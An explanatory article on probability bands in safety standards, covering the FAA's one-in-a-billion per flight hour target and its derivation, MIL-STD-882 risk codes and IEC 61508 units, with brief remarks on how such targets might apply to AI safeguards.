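# Order-of-magnitude probability targets in aviation, military and industrial safety standards, and their use for AI safeguards

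## What is a probability band, and what is it a probability of?

A probability band is a named range of likelihood, such as "remote" or "extremely improbable", that is usually one or more powers of ten wide. Safety standards for aircraft, weapons and industrial plant sort possible failures into these bands, and the band they allow for a failure depends on how much harm it would do. In the best-known case, airliner certification, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The US military standard MIL-STD-882 and the industrial standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic and computerised safety equipment, have their own bands. A newer question is whether there could be similar targets for AI safeguards, the measures developers use to prevent harm from an AI system, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and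 access limits.

### Powers of ten

Engineers write small probabilities as powers of ten. The exponent gives the number of zeros, so 10^-2 is one in a hundred, 10^-6 is one in a million, 10^-9 is one in a billion, and 3 × 10^-9 is three in a billion. Each factor of ten is an order of magnitude. A machine that fails at a rate of 10^-3 per hour runs for an average of about six weeks between failures, while one that fails at 10^-9 per hour runs for an average of about 114,000 years.

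Assessors round to the nearest step partly for convenience. A former ExxonMobil engineer explains in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that assessors with hundreds or thousands of risks to compare often round each probability to 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on.

The better reason for using order-of-magnitude bands is that the data rarely support anything finer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners in the United States, gives guidance in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) on how manufacturers may show that aircraft systems are safe enough. The guidance says that component failure records are usually not precise enough for accurate estimates, which is why its numerical limits carry the words "on the order of". For the two rarest bands, a result up to three times the limit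 can still pass, so 3 × 10^-9 can count as 10^-9. Errors also multiply when failure rates are combined. If an event requires two independent failures and an analyst overestimates each rate by a factor of three, the product is nine times too high.

Sometimes the figures disagree far more than that. The FAA's table of accepted probabilities gives two values for how often a flight gets into a condition that calls for a stall warning. One is 10^-2 per flight, credited to in-service observation, and the other is 4 × 10^-6 per flight, from a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The second is 2,500 times smaller than the first, so a second decimal place would not be justified in a calculation that used either.

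### Per what?

A probability of this kind can't be interpreted without its unit of exposure. If a failure has a constant rate of λ per hour, the expected number of failures in t hours is λt, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The table shows the results for a rate of 10^-9 per flight hour and an imaginary airliner type with 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 20 years.

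| Exposure | Flight hours | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flight hour | 1 | 10^-9 | 1 in a billion |
| One flight of 2.5 hours | 2.5 | 2.5 × 10^-9 | 1 in 400 million |
| One aircraft, one year | 3,000 | 3 × 10^-6 | 1 in 330,000 |
| One aircraft, whole life | 60,000 | 6 × 10^-5 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Whole fleet, one year | 15 million | 0.015 | 1 in 67 |
| Whole fleet, whole life | 300 million | 0.3 | about 1 in 4 |

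The rate is the same in every row. The danger to a passenger on one flight is negligible, but the failure has about one chance in four of occurring at least once over the life of the fleet. The aviation band for 10^-9 also has a verbal definition, a failure condition that nobody anticipates in the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type. For a fleet this large, the rate barely meets that definition. Rushby, in *Aircraft Software Certification*, works in the opposite direction, deriving the hourly figure from the verbal requirement. The calculation also assumes a constant rate; the FAA asks for the rate of mature parts, after early defects have appeared and before wear-out begins.

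Probability per flight hour suits a danger that lasts the whole flight, but on long flights it can understate a danger confined to one phase, such as landing. If a fault matters only at landing and has a probability of 5 × 10^-9 per flight, averaging over a ten-hour flight gives 5 × 10^-10 per hour. This is within a limit of 10^-9, although the hours of cruising don't make the landing safer. In such cases, the FAA applies the requirement per flight, dividing by one hour regardless of the flight's length. The fault's probability is then 5 × 10^-9, which exceeds the limit.

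Protective equipment that is idle most of the time, such as an emergency shut-off valve, needs a different unit, the probability of failure on demand. This is the chance that the equipment does not work when the plant needs it. Engineers multiply it by the number of demands per year to get a frequency. If a valve fails on one demand in 100 and the plant needs it once every ten years, there will be on average one unprotected emergency every thousand years. If the plant needs the same valve every month, there will be one about every eight years.

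IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), uses both kinds of unit. Its volume of definitions, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), sets the lowest targets allowed for a single safety system at 10^-5 per demand for equipment that rarely has to act and 10^-9 per hour for equipment that acts often or continuously. The two figures are on different scales, so the second is not ten thousand times stricter than the first.

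Oil refineries usually state risk per year, and NASA states the risk to a crew per mission. Writers on AI do not always give a unit. In an informal illustration, Khlaaf (2023), *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, puts harmfully biased output from a language model in an "occasional" band, between 10^-3 and 10^-1. The illustration gives no unit, and the band's description, "will occur several times", does not indicate one. If the figure is per response, a model that gives a million responses a day produces between 1,000 and 100,000 biased ones daily. If it is per system lifetime, most such systems never produce one.

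### Worse outcomes must be rarer

Risk, in the IEC definition, combines the probability of harm with the severity of that harm. Severity is harder to measure than likelihood, so standards divide it into a handful of classes. The FAA has five:

- **No safety effect:** the failure may inconvenience passengers.
- **Minor:** it slightly reduces safety margins or gives the crew a little more work.
- **Major:** it reduces safety margins significantly and may injure people.
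- **Hazardous:** it overloads the crew so badly that nobody can rely on them to do their tasks properly, or it seriously injures or kills a small number of people.
- **Catastrophic:** it kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

Industrial firms do much the same. The former ExxonMobil engineer describes injury classes ranging from first aid to hospital treatment, long-term disability and death. The engineer also notes that assessors generally put even financial losses into classes, although those losses can already be measured in money.

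Standards then tie severity to likelihood, so that the allowed probability falls as the harm grows. An accident that kills 100 people with a probability of 10^-6 a year causes as many deaths on average as one that kills a single person with a probability of 10^-4 a year. If both had the same probability limit, the limit would permit a hundred times more expected harm from the larger accident. Severity classes are cruder than death counts because they are ranks, which cannot be multiplied by a probability. The top class also has no upper limit, so in aviation an accident that kills two people falls in the same class as one that kills five hundred.

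### A broken part, a failure condition, a death

The IEC's introductory report *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005) describes a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover to clean the blade, an interlock cuts power to the motor and applies a brake. How reliable the interlock must be depends on how severe the injury could be, from a bruise to the loss of a hand, and on how often the operator lifts the cover, which could be many times a day or less than once a month.

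People often confuse the probability that a part fails, the probability that a dangerous condition arises and the probability that someone is injured. Suppose that this machine's switch, circuit and brake each fail once in 10,000 lifts of the cover, and that a mechanic repairs every fault at once. The blade keeps turning if any one of them fails, so the dangerous condition arises on about three lifts in 10,000, or 0.3 times a year if the operator lifts the cover 1,000 times a year. If the operator notices in time on 49 occasions out of 50, injuries occur at a rate of 0.006 a year, or roughly one in 170 years. Quoting the rate of the dangerous condition as the rate of injury would therefore overstate the injury rate by a factor of fifty.

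Here the dangerous condition is more likely than the failure of any single part. With duplicated equipment it is less likely, because both copies must fail to cause it. The IEC notes that whether a dangerous event hurts anyone depends on whether people are exposed to it and whether they can escape.

Aviation sets its probability targets for failure conditions. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a component, part or element from working as intended. A failure condition is a state that affects the aircraft or people, and to which one or more failures or errors contribute, taking account of the phase of flight, the weather and other outside events. The figure of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. It is not an acceptable failure rate for the aircraft as a whole, as the safety researcher Phil Koopman pointed out in an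 exchange quoted in *Difference between software reliability and astrology* (Ladkin, 2024). An aircraft with fifty catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a combined rate of about 5 × 10^-8 per hour.

The FAA states that its probability values are not accident-rate goals or expectations. Among other things, the calculation leaves out the chance of pilot error, because the agency does not consider it feasible to quantify.

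### Random and systematic failure

A relay contact wearing through is a random failure. Nobody can tell when a particular relay will fail, but records of thousands of similar relays give a good idea of how many will fail in a year. A systematic failure can come from a race condition, an example Khlaaf gives, in which two processes in a program wrongly use the same stored value at the same moment. Every copy of the program contains the fault, and it will cause trouble whenever the timing recurs, until somebody changes the program.

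*Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) reproduces the IEC 61508 definitions of random hardware failure and systematic failure. Random hardware failures come from physical degradation and occur "at predictable rates but at unpredictable (i.e. random) times". A systematic failure has a definite cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation can remove. The standard counts every failure of a safety system that is not a random hardware failure as systematic. Ladkin warns that "random" in the standard means "that your kit breaks", which is different from how statisticians use the word.

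The difference matters most where designers rely on duplication. Bell, of the UK's Health and Safety Executive, described the problem while IEC 61508 was still a draft. Two copies of a part seldom wear out together, so the chance that both fail at random is the product of their separate chances. If each channel has a 10^-3 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 10^-6. But a mistake in the software specification can make both channels fail at once, and the second channel gives no protection against it.

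It is less clear whether a systematic failure has a probability at all. A software fault always takes effect when triggered, but its triggers may occur irregularly, so in principle the failures have some rate. The IEC holds that nobody can in general quantify this rate, but it lets a manufacturer claim that a safety function has achieved its numerical target if all the standard's requirements have been met, including those for avoiding and controlling systematic faults. For systematic failures, the number therefore rests on confidence in how the work was done, not on a measured rate.

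Aviation treats random and systematic failures separately. Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the requirement of 10^-9 per hour for civil transport aircraft excludes software faults. For complex systems, the FAA relies instead on development assurance, which requires rigour in specifying, building and checking the system, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. Khlaaf argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible, and that machine learning has the same problem and others. Most disputes about numerical safety targets, for both conventional software and AI, depend on the difference between random and systematic failure.

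### Target, estimate and demonstrated rate

A figure such as 10^-9 per hour for a system can be a target, an estimate or a demonstrated rate. A target is the rate a regulator or a company requires. An estimate is the rate analysts calculate for a design, usually from the failure rates of its parts and a fault tree, which is a diagram of how those failures combine. A demonstrated rate is one that the records of tests or operation support.

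The FAA's average probability per flight hour is by definition an estimate. It is the number of times analysts predict a failure condition will occur over the operating life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the hours they expect those aircraft to fly. Manufacturers have to produce it before most of those hours have been flown.

NASA's target for crewed spaceflight is at most a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, according to the MIRI essay, while the actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1 in 100. The comparison is rough because many of those launches used vehicles that never had to meet this limit.

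At 10^-9 per hour, a gap of that size would be very hard to detect. If the true rate for the imaginary fleet of 5,000 aircraft were 3 × 10^-9, three times the target, the fleet would still have about a 40 per cent chance of flying all its 300 million hours without an event. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the fleet meets the target, though even one event would cast doubt on the estimate. Under FAA guidance, a calculated 10^-9 is not enough to show compliance if relevant experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

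## Where did aviation's figure of one in a billion per flight hour come from?

British regulators produced the figure in two stages, for Concorde in the 1960s and then for other airliners. They took the accident rate of the time, estimated how much of it came from aircraft systems, and divided that share among a hundred hypothetical system failures that could destroy an aircraft. All the inputs were round numbers, and European regulators describe the hundred as arbitrary.

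### Rules without numbers

Early airworthiness codes prescribed specific design features and gave no failure rates. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, quotes one that required guards on chain sprockets so that the chain could not jam. Tye and Lloyd (1981), in *Is it Safe?*, recall that the codes dealt with possible failures by requiring duplicate or standby systems "in a somewhat arbitrary fashion".

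This was good enough while each system worked on its own. But several systems that an aircraft needed to stay in the air came to depend on electrical power, and automatic landing equipment added many more connections in the early 1960s. Inspectors could no longer tell whether such a design was safe by checking it against a list of approved details. So regulators began to state the level of safety they expected, and left manufacturers to show by analysis and testing that they had reached it.

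Aviation regulators described likelihood in words long before they used figures. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the regulation behind the current American requirements, the term "extremely remote" appeared in US rules as early as 1945. The agency describes it as the predecessor of "extremely improbable". It is now one step less strict than that term and applies to hazardous failure conditions.

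### The derivation

The FAA sets out the steps in a historical appendix to its 2024 circular. For Concorde, British regulators reckoned that a severe accident happened about once in a million flight hours, or 10^-6 per hour. They put roughly 10 per cent of those accidents down to the design of aircraft systems. Severe accidents from that cause should therefore happen less than once in ten million hours:

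10^-6 × 0.1 = 10^-7 per flight hour

The Concorde standard did not include the 10^-9 figure. It set numerical limits for the milder classes of failure condition but not for individual catastrophic ones, because under its fail-safe principle no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure was. It only required that the combined probability of all catastrophic failure conditions stay within 10^-7.

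A limit on the total is awkward to apply. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains why in its rules for large aeroplanes, on the pages headed *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*: nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the total until analysts have put numbers on all its systems together. The British had found this onerous when they certified Concorde. So when they carried the approach over to the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, their general code, they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems and gave each an equal share:

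10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

Engineers working on the brakes now had a limit of their own, and did not have to wait for the results from the autopilot.

Vincent's account starts from a different figure, about four accidents per million hours from all causes in the 1970s. Ten per cent of that is 4 × 10^-7, and according to Vincent, regulators chose 10^-7 because they wanted an improvement. In EASA's version, new designs only had to be no worse than existing ones. The two accounts reach the same answer because bands this wide allow a lot of rounding, but they differ on the target's purpose.

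Lloyd and Tye also discussed the figure in *Systematic Safety*, which the UK Civil Aviation Authority published in 1982. The book is long out of print, but Ladkin quotes the passage. Lloyd and Tye multiply the hundred conditions by 10^-9 to get back to 10^-7, then apply this to a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year. Some catastrophic failure condition would occur in the fleet about once in "30 odd years", which they considered close to "virtually never".

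Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, uses the same example to derive the figure without an accident rate. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten subsystems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures, and the aim is to expect none of these failures in the life of the fleet, each failure can have a probability of about 10^-9 per hour. This agrees with the British result because of the size of the fleet. The hundred possible failures have a total rate of 10^-7 per hour, so one is expected in ten million hours, although the aim was none, and the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent.

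### How good are the assumptions?

The FAA describes the 10 per cent share as a rough estimate. Even a share of 30 per cent would have given a final figure of 3 × 10^-9, which the agency can accept today as being on the order of 10^-9. A more serious difficulty is that most accidents have several causes, which Ladkin says Lloyd and Tye knew well. If an instrument fails and the crew then loses control, an investigator could count the accident against the system, the crew or both. The share therefore depends partly on how people classify accidents.

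The starting accident rate also reflected only one period. If the principle is that new aircraft should be no worse than existing ones, the target should become stricter as the accident rate falls. Regulators have never redone the calculation with a lower rate, and the FAA's guidance on the figures has not changed since the 1970s.

The count of 100 conditions is the weakest input. EASA writes that regulators assumed it "arbitrarily", and the FAA calls the hundred conditions theoretical. In the exchange that prompted Ladkin to quote the book, Koopman remembered the number as perhaps ten. Vincent notes in Vertical that few conditions are catastrophic at the level of the whole aircraft, such as an unrecoverable loss of control or the loss of all cockpit displays when the crew is flying on instruments. An analyst who works system by system, however, could list many separate conditions that each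 lead to loss of control.

The amount of risk the rule permits depends on how finely analysts divide the list. Each condition has an allowance of 10^-9, so describing one danger as ten conditions raises its combined allowance to 10^-8 without any change to the aircraft.

A modern airliner may well have more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions. Designers have added safety-critical functions over the decades, and the FAA says systems such as avionics and fly-by-wire controls are much more integrated than they were in 1970. The agency introduced numerical values in 1982 to keep the spread of such systems from making catastrophic accidents more likely, but a fixed limit for each condition cannot guarantee this. With 300 conditions at the limit, the total would be 3 × 10^-7 per flight hour, three times what the Concorde standard allowed. Since the requirement applies to each condition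 separately, a manufacturer can comply without adding up the probabilities.

Dividing the total equally among conditions is also a matter of convenience. Suppose one condition has a probability of 9 × 10^-8 per hour and 99 others have 10^-10 each. The total is just under 10^-7, so the aircraft would meet the Concorde limit, but the one condition would fail the present rule. An aircraft can also have many more than 100 conditions and stay well within the original limit, since 300 conditions averaging 10^-10 would total only 3 × 10^-8. How strict 10^-9 per condition is for a particular aircraft therefore depends on how many conditions it has and how far below 10^-9 most of them fall.

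### "Not anticipated to occur"

The figure of 10^-9 per flight hour is supposed to match the verbal definition of "extremely improbable", and it does for Lloyd and Tye's fleet. A single failure condition with that probability would be expected to occur 0.01 times in the fleet's ten million hours.

Fleets have grown since then. In the imaginary fleet of 5,000 aircraft, one condition at the limit gives 0.3 expected events, so a hundred such conditions give 30. Over 20 years, that is an average of one catastrophe every eight months from system failures alone. Reducing the expected total to one would require a limit of about 3 × 10^-11 for each condition. Ladkin gives 1,115 as the number of Boeing 787s in service in 2024. If each flew 3,000 hours a year and had a hundred conditions at the limit, that smaller fleet would have a catastrophe about every three years on average.

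These figures are not forecasts, because actual failure conditions may be less probable than the limit allows. But they show that the numerical limit no longer matches the verbal definition. In a large fleet, the definition no longer holds for the hundred failure conditions, taken together, that Lloyd and Tye had in mind when they wrote "virtually never".

The FAA says it wants "extremely improbable" to describe a condition that nobody expects on any transport aeroplane covered by the standard, but because it certifies one type at a time, it has to judge each application separately. If ten types each flew 300 million hours with the same condition at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour, we would expect three events.

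### The full set of bands

The FAA's current scheme ties the five severity classes to four probability bands. Each figure is an average probability per flight hour and is given as "on the order of" that value.

| Severity | Required band | Probability per flight hour | Meaning in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | No limit | No requirement |
| Minor | Probable | 10^-3 or less, but above 10^-5 | One or more times in the life of each aircraft |
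| Major | Remote | 10^-5 or less, but above 10^-7 | Not expected on each aircraft, but may happen several times across a number of aircraft of the type |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | 10^-7 or less, but above 10^-9 | Not expected on each aircraft, but may happen a few times across all aircraft of the type |
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | 10^-9 or less | Not expected in the life of all aircraft of the type |

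The lower end of each probability band only marks where the next named band begins, so a manufacturer may always make failures rarer than the band requires. The FAA does not ask for a calculation for minor failure conditions, because it regards ordinary industry practice as sufficient.

For major failure conditions, "on the order of" allows a factor of two, so a calculated 2 × 10^-5 can pass. In the two rarest bands, the usual allowance is a factor of three, and the FAA may accept more in a particular case because the calculation becomes less certain as the probabilities shrink. Even with the usual allowance, a hundred catastrophic conditions at 3 × 10^-9 each would add up to 3 × 10^-7, three times the original budget.

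### No single failure may be catastrophic

Catastrophic failure conditions must meet the 10^-9 probability requirement, and none of them may result from a single failure. Designers must assume that any one component, connection or other element will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and must show that the aircraft would survive. A design in which one broken control linkage could bring down the aircraft would be unacceptable even if the linkage had a calculated failure rate of 10^-12 per hour.

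The rule also applies to any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent, because the FAA treats them as a single failure. For example, two hydraulic systems may count as one if their pipes run side by side and one burst component could cut both.

The FAA makes a narrow exception for physically implausible failures. It will disregard a failure mode if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude without hesitation that it would not occur. It forbids probabilistic methods in making this judgement. The European counterpart of the FAA's 1988 circular also warned that service experience without the failure "may be extensive, but it can never be enough".

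The Concorde standard could leave catastrophic conditions without a probability figure of their own because the main protection was that several things had to go wrong together. The figure came later, as a check on how often they would. *Planning for super safety* (2016), a paper on the history of fail-safe design, argues that fail-safe design is the most important discipline in aviation safety and that present safety levels would be impossible without it.

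Some dangers fall outside the scheme. Uncontained engine rotor bursts and debris from broken propellers have separate requirements. Emergency evacuation equipment does too, and for it the FAA has not managed to define scenarios from which a manufacturer could calculate a probability.

### What the number counts for in certification

The regulation, section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness standards, requires catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable". The figure of 10^-9 is in the circular, which is guidance without the force of law, and a manufacturer may propose another way of showing compliance. For very simple and conventional equipment, the FAA may accept engineering judgement with no calculation.

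A calculated probability within the limit is "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. The manufacturer has to deal with any combination of faults that has already occurred in service, even if its calculated probability is 10^-10.

The FAA says its values are not accident-rate goals, although they came from an accident rate. The British used that rate to choose a limit for a particular kind of analysis. The analysis covers hazards the FAA calls "statistically controllable", chiefly equipment failures with known rates, and leaves out much of what causes accidents, such as pilot error. A total of 10^-7 per hour from the hazards it covers would therefore not mean a total accident rate of 10^-7 per hour.

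The FAA no longer uses the original arithmetic to justify the values. It says it keeps them because fail-safe design, together with its qualitative and numerical guidance, has produced acceptable safety in service. This reasoning supports the approach as a whole, but we cannot tell from the accident record how much the number contributed and how much came from duplication, inspection and engineering judgement.

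### Three versions of the American guidance

The FAA first adopted the British approach in September 1982, in the circular AC 25.1309-1. It kept the probabilities almost unchanged but sorted functions into non-essential, essential and critical. The essential category covered both the "major" and "hazardous" British classes.

In 1988 the agency issued a revised version, AC 25.1309-1A, aligned with the guidance of Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, a predecessor of EASA. The European guidance kept "hazardous" as a class with its own probability range, while the American text only implied something similar. Two decades later, Rushby was working from the American text and had to interpolate the 10^-7 for hazardous failures from the figures stated for the classes on either side. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* criticizes both American versions for giving only two ambiguous sentences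 on the numerical criteria and no rationale, which led companies and regulators to interpret them differently.

A joint working group of regulators and manufacturers drafted fuller guidance, known as the "Arsenal" version. EASA adopted the group's recommendations in its first rules for large aeroplanes in October 2003, but the FAA did not adopt them at the time. Manufacturers seeking approval from both agencies had to satisfy both sets of rules or negotiate exceptions. When the FAA proposed its own revision in 2022, nearly all the organisations that commented asked it to move closer to the European text.

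The current version, AC 25.1309-1B, followed in August 2024. It has the same five severity classes as the European guidance, including "hazardous", though the FAA says it has harmonised the underlying rules only "to the extent possible". The main new requirement covers catastrophes caused by just two failures, one of which could go unnoticed for more than one flight. An aircraft with the hidden fault is one failure away from catastrophe, even if the average risk over all flights is below 10^-9. EASA's version therefore requires the risk to be no worse than "remote" once the hidden fault is present. The figure of 10^-9 has stayed the same throughout.

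### Different aircraft, different numbers

The same method gives a much less demanding answer for light aircraft. In its 2011 circular for small aeroplanes, AC 23.1309-1E, the FAA starts from about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours for light single-engined aeroplanes in restricted visibility. It again attributes 10 per cent to systems, but assumes ten catastrophic failure conditions in place of a hundred:

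10^-4 × 0.1 ÷ 10 = 10^-6 per flight hour

This limit applies to aeroplanes with one piston engine that weigh up to 6,000 pounds. It tightens to 10^-7 for aeroplanes in the same weight range with several piston engines or one turbine, to 10^-8 for heavier small aeroplanes, and to 10^-9 for commuter aircraft.

The limit for light aeroplanes is a thousand times looser than the limit for airliners. A factor of ten comes from light aeroplanes having fewer systems that could cause a catastrophe, and the remaining factor of a hundred comes from their worse accident record. Requiring new designs to be no worse than old ones will always give the laxest targets to the types of aircraft that crash most.

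Regulators do not always base the target on the size of the aircraft. In 2021 Vincent reported that EASA planned to apply 10^-9 to electric vertical take-off aircraft carrying passengers over congested areas, although these are far smaller than airliners. These aircraft had no long accident record from which to derive a target, so EASA used the airliner figure for a service that would put paying passengers and people on the ground at risk.

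## What do the probability levels in the US military standard MIL-STD-882 mean?

US weapons programmes use MIL-STD-882 to rate how likely each possible accident is and how much harm it would do. The rating determines how senior an official must accept the risk. The standard sets no general probability limit like aviation's one in a billion. It covers everything from trucks to missiles, and Khlaaf has proposed adapting it for AI. The current edition is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, with small changes from 2023.

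### Six levels

MIL-STD-882E describes each probability level twice, once for a single item and once for a fleet. An optional appendix adds example numbers.

| Level | One item, over its life | Whole fleet | Range in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent | Likely to occur often | Occurs continuously | 10^-1 or more |
| B, Probable | Will occur several times | Will occur frequently | 10^-2 up to 10^-1 |
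| C, Occasional | Likely to occur at some time | Will occur several times | 10^-3 up to 10^-2 |
| D, Remote | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | 10^-6 up to 10^-3 |
| E, Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it won't occur | Unlikely but possible | Below 10^-6 |
| F, Eliminated | Cannot occur | Cannot occur | None |

The levels describe the probability of a "mishap", meaning an accident that injures people or damages property or the environment. Level F applies only when the hazard has been removed altogether, so no amount of training, warnings or protective equipment can justify it.

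The "probable" and "occasional" levels each span a factor of ten in probability, but "remote" spans a factor of a thousand. "Improbable" has no lower limit, so accidents with probabilities of 10^-7 and 10^-12 are assigned the same level.

The numbers also don't match the verbal definitions well. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D* (2000) defines a "probable" mishap as one that will occur several times in the life of an item, with a probability between 10^-2 and 10^-1 in that life. These can't both be true, because if a truck has at most a one in ten chance of a particular kind of accident in its whole life, most trucks will never have it. The 2012 edition keeps the words and the numbers but no longer ties the numbers to the life of one item.

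The fleet description that fits a given probability depends on the size of the fleet. An accident with a lifetime probability of 10^-4 per item would probably never happen in a fleet of 100 aircraft, but we would expect ten cases among 100,000 rifles. The Department of Defense therefore asks programmes to define the fleet before they use these descriptions.

### A lifetime, a flight hour or a sortie

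Probability is traditionally measured over an item's lifetime, but a programme may instead measure it per missile firing, flight hour, mile driven or year of service. The programme has to document the numerical definitions it uses.

For aircraft, the U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness (AW) Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2017) replaces the lifetime ranges with ranges per flight hour or per sortie. The last column below applies the hourly ranges to an imaginary aircraft that flies 8,000 hours in its life.

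| Level | Air Force range, per flight hour or sortie | Expected accidents in 8,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10^-3 or more | 8 or more |
| Probable | 10^-4 up to 10^-3 | 0.8 to 8 |
| Occasional | 10^-5 up to 10^-4 | 0.08 to 0.8 |
| Remote | 10^-6 up to 10^-5 | 0.008 to 0.08 |
| Improbable | Below 10^-6 | Less than 0.008 |

Here the middle bands each span a factor of ten, and the numbers match the words better. For example, an accident at the upper end of "probable" would happen several times to one aircraft.

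The same equipment can fall at different levels on the two scales. In the conference presentation *MIL-STD-882E*, Smith (2012) considers an item that fails on average once in 100,000 hours and is used for 2,000 hours. Its chance of failing in that time is 1 − e^(−2,000/100,000), or about 2 per cent, which is "probable" on the lifetime scale. Its hourly failure rate is 10^-5, which is "occasional" on the Air Force scale.

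Programmes may state probability per flight hour or per sortie, and the choice can also change the level. If an accident has a probability of 5 × 10^-6 per flight hour and the average sortie lasts four hours, its probability per sortie is 2 × 10^-5. The accident is "remote" per flight hour but "occasional" per sortie. The Air Force encourages programmes with crewed aircraft to use sorties because the result is more cautious, but it accepts flight hours for drones that stay up for many hours at a time.

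The Air Force would class a fatal accident with a probability of 10^-7 per flight hour as "improbable", its rarest level, but a civil manufacturer must make a catastrophic failure condition a hundred times rarer than that.

### From a level to a signature

To rate a risk, analysts combine the probability level with one of four severity categories:

- **Catastrophic (1):** death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.
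- **Critical (2):** permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- **Marginal (3):** an injury or illness that costs at least one working day, moderate reversible environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- **Negligible (4):** anything less.

A single death is enough to put an accident in the top severity category, whereas the FAA's catastrophic class requires at least two. The severity number and the probability letter together form a risk assessment code, such as 1D for a catastrophic accident of remote probability. A matrix converts each code into one of four risk levels.

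| Severity | A, Frequent | B, Probable | C, Occasional | D, Remote | E, Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| 2, Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| 3, Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 4, Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering weapons systems, specifies who must accept each level of risk. The component acquisition executive, who is the top acquisition official of a military service or agency, or that official's counterpart for the whole department accepts high risks. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, accepts serious risks, and the individual programme's manager accepts medium and low risks. A representative of the equipment's users must also agree before an official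 accepts a high or serious risk. In the Air Force, program executive officers became "portfolio acquisition executives" in July 2026, according to the acquisition website AFACPO.

An official can therefore accept a high risk, where a civil regulator would refuse a certificate. Even when a risk is rated low, the standard requires programmes to eliminate the hazard if they can, and otherwise to reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance permit. They have to try a safer design first, then protective devices, then warnings, and then procedures and training.

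### A gun that fires by accident

Smith works through a fault tree for a gun firing unintentionally and gets a probability of 1.08 × 10^-4. This lies between 10^-6 and 10^-3, so it is level D, "remote". Assuming the shot could kill someone, the code is 1D and the risk is serious. A program executive officer has to formally accept the risk, with the agreement of the users' representative.

The gun could become much safer without its rating changing. If engineers made an accidental shot ten times less likely, the probability would be about 10^-5 and the code would still be 1D. They would have to make it more than 108 times less likely to reach "improbable" and lower the risk to medium.

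The risk level depends heavily on the unit of the probability, which Smith does not give. The fault tree's result is an "unavailability", which normally means the chance of finding a system in a failed state at a given moment. If 1.08 × 10^-4 were instead the chance of an accidental shot on each mission, and the gun went on 100 missions in its life, the lifetime probability would be about 1.1 per cent. The probability level would then be "probable", and the risk would be high.

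Another of Smith's examples uses accident records for the US military's mine-resistant trucks. The military had 20,000 in the field and had counted 751 rollovers in just under five years, 21 of which killed a total of 32 Americans. Smith rates the probability as "occasional" because rollovers will happen several times across the fleet. Dividing the 751 rollovers by the number of trucks gives about 4 × 10^-2, which is "probable", while dividing the 21 fatal ones gives about 10^-3, which is "occasional". Smith's rating therefore fits the fatal rollovers better than rollovers as a whole. An analyst who combined the frequency of all rollovers with the severity of the fatal ones would overstate the risk of death by a factor of 36.

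### Editions C, D and E

According to Smith, the example quantitative values in edition E are the same as in C and D. The editions differ in which event the probability applies to and in how much of the scheme is compulsory.

Under edition C, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), analysts rated the probability that a hazard would arise and the severity of the worst credible accident that could follow. Under edition D, they rated the probability of the accident itself and the severity of the "most reasonable credible mishap". For the gun, analysts could ask under edition C how often it would fire by accident, while under edition D they would ask how often it would fire by accident and hurt someone.

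Edition D also offered programmes an optional design rule for safety-critical command functions. A catastrophic or critical accident must require at least three independent failures. This is stricter than the civil rule that no single failure may be catastrophic.

Edition E added level F and made the definitions and the matrix mandatory unless a programme gets approval for its own version, but the numbers stayed in the optional appendix. According to Smith, a study for the Pentagon had found that compulsory quantitative analysis could lead to wrong conclusions and a false sense of certainty. Under the standard, numerical data are still preferable to judgement where suitable data exist.

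Edition E also raised the financial thresholds. An accident that costs $2 million and injures no one was catastrophic in edition D, where the threshold was $1 million, but is only critical in edition E. If the probability of such an accident is "remote", its risk is now medium instead of serious, and a more junior official can accept it.

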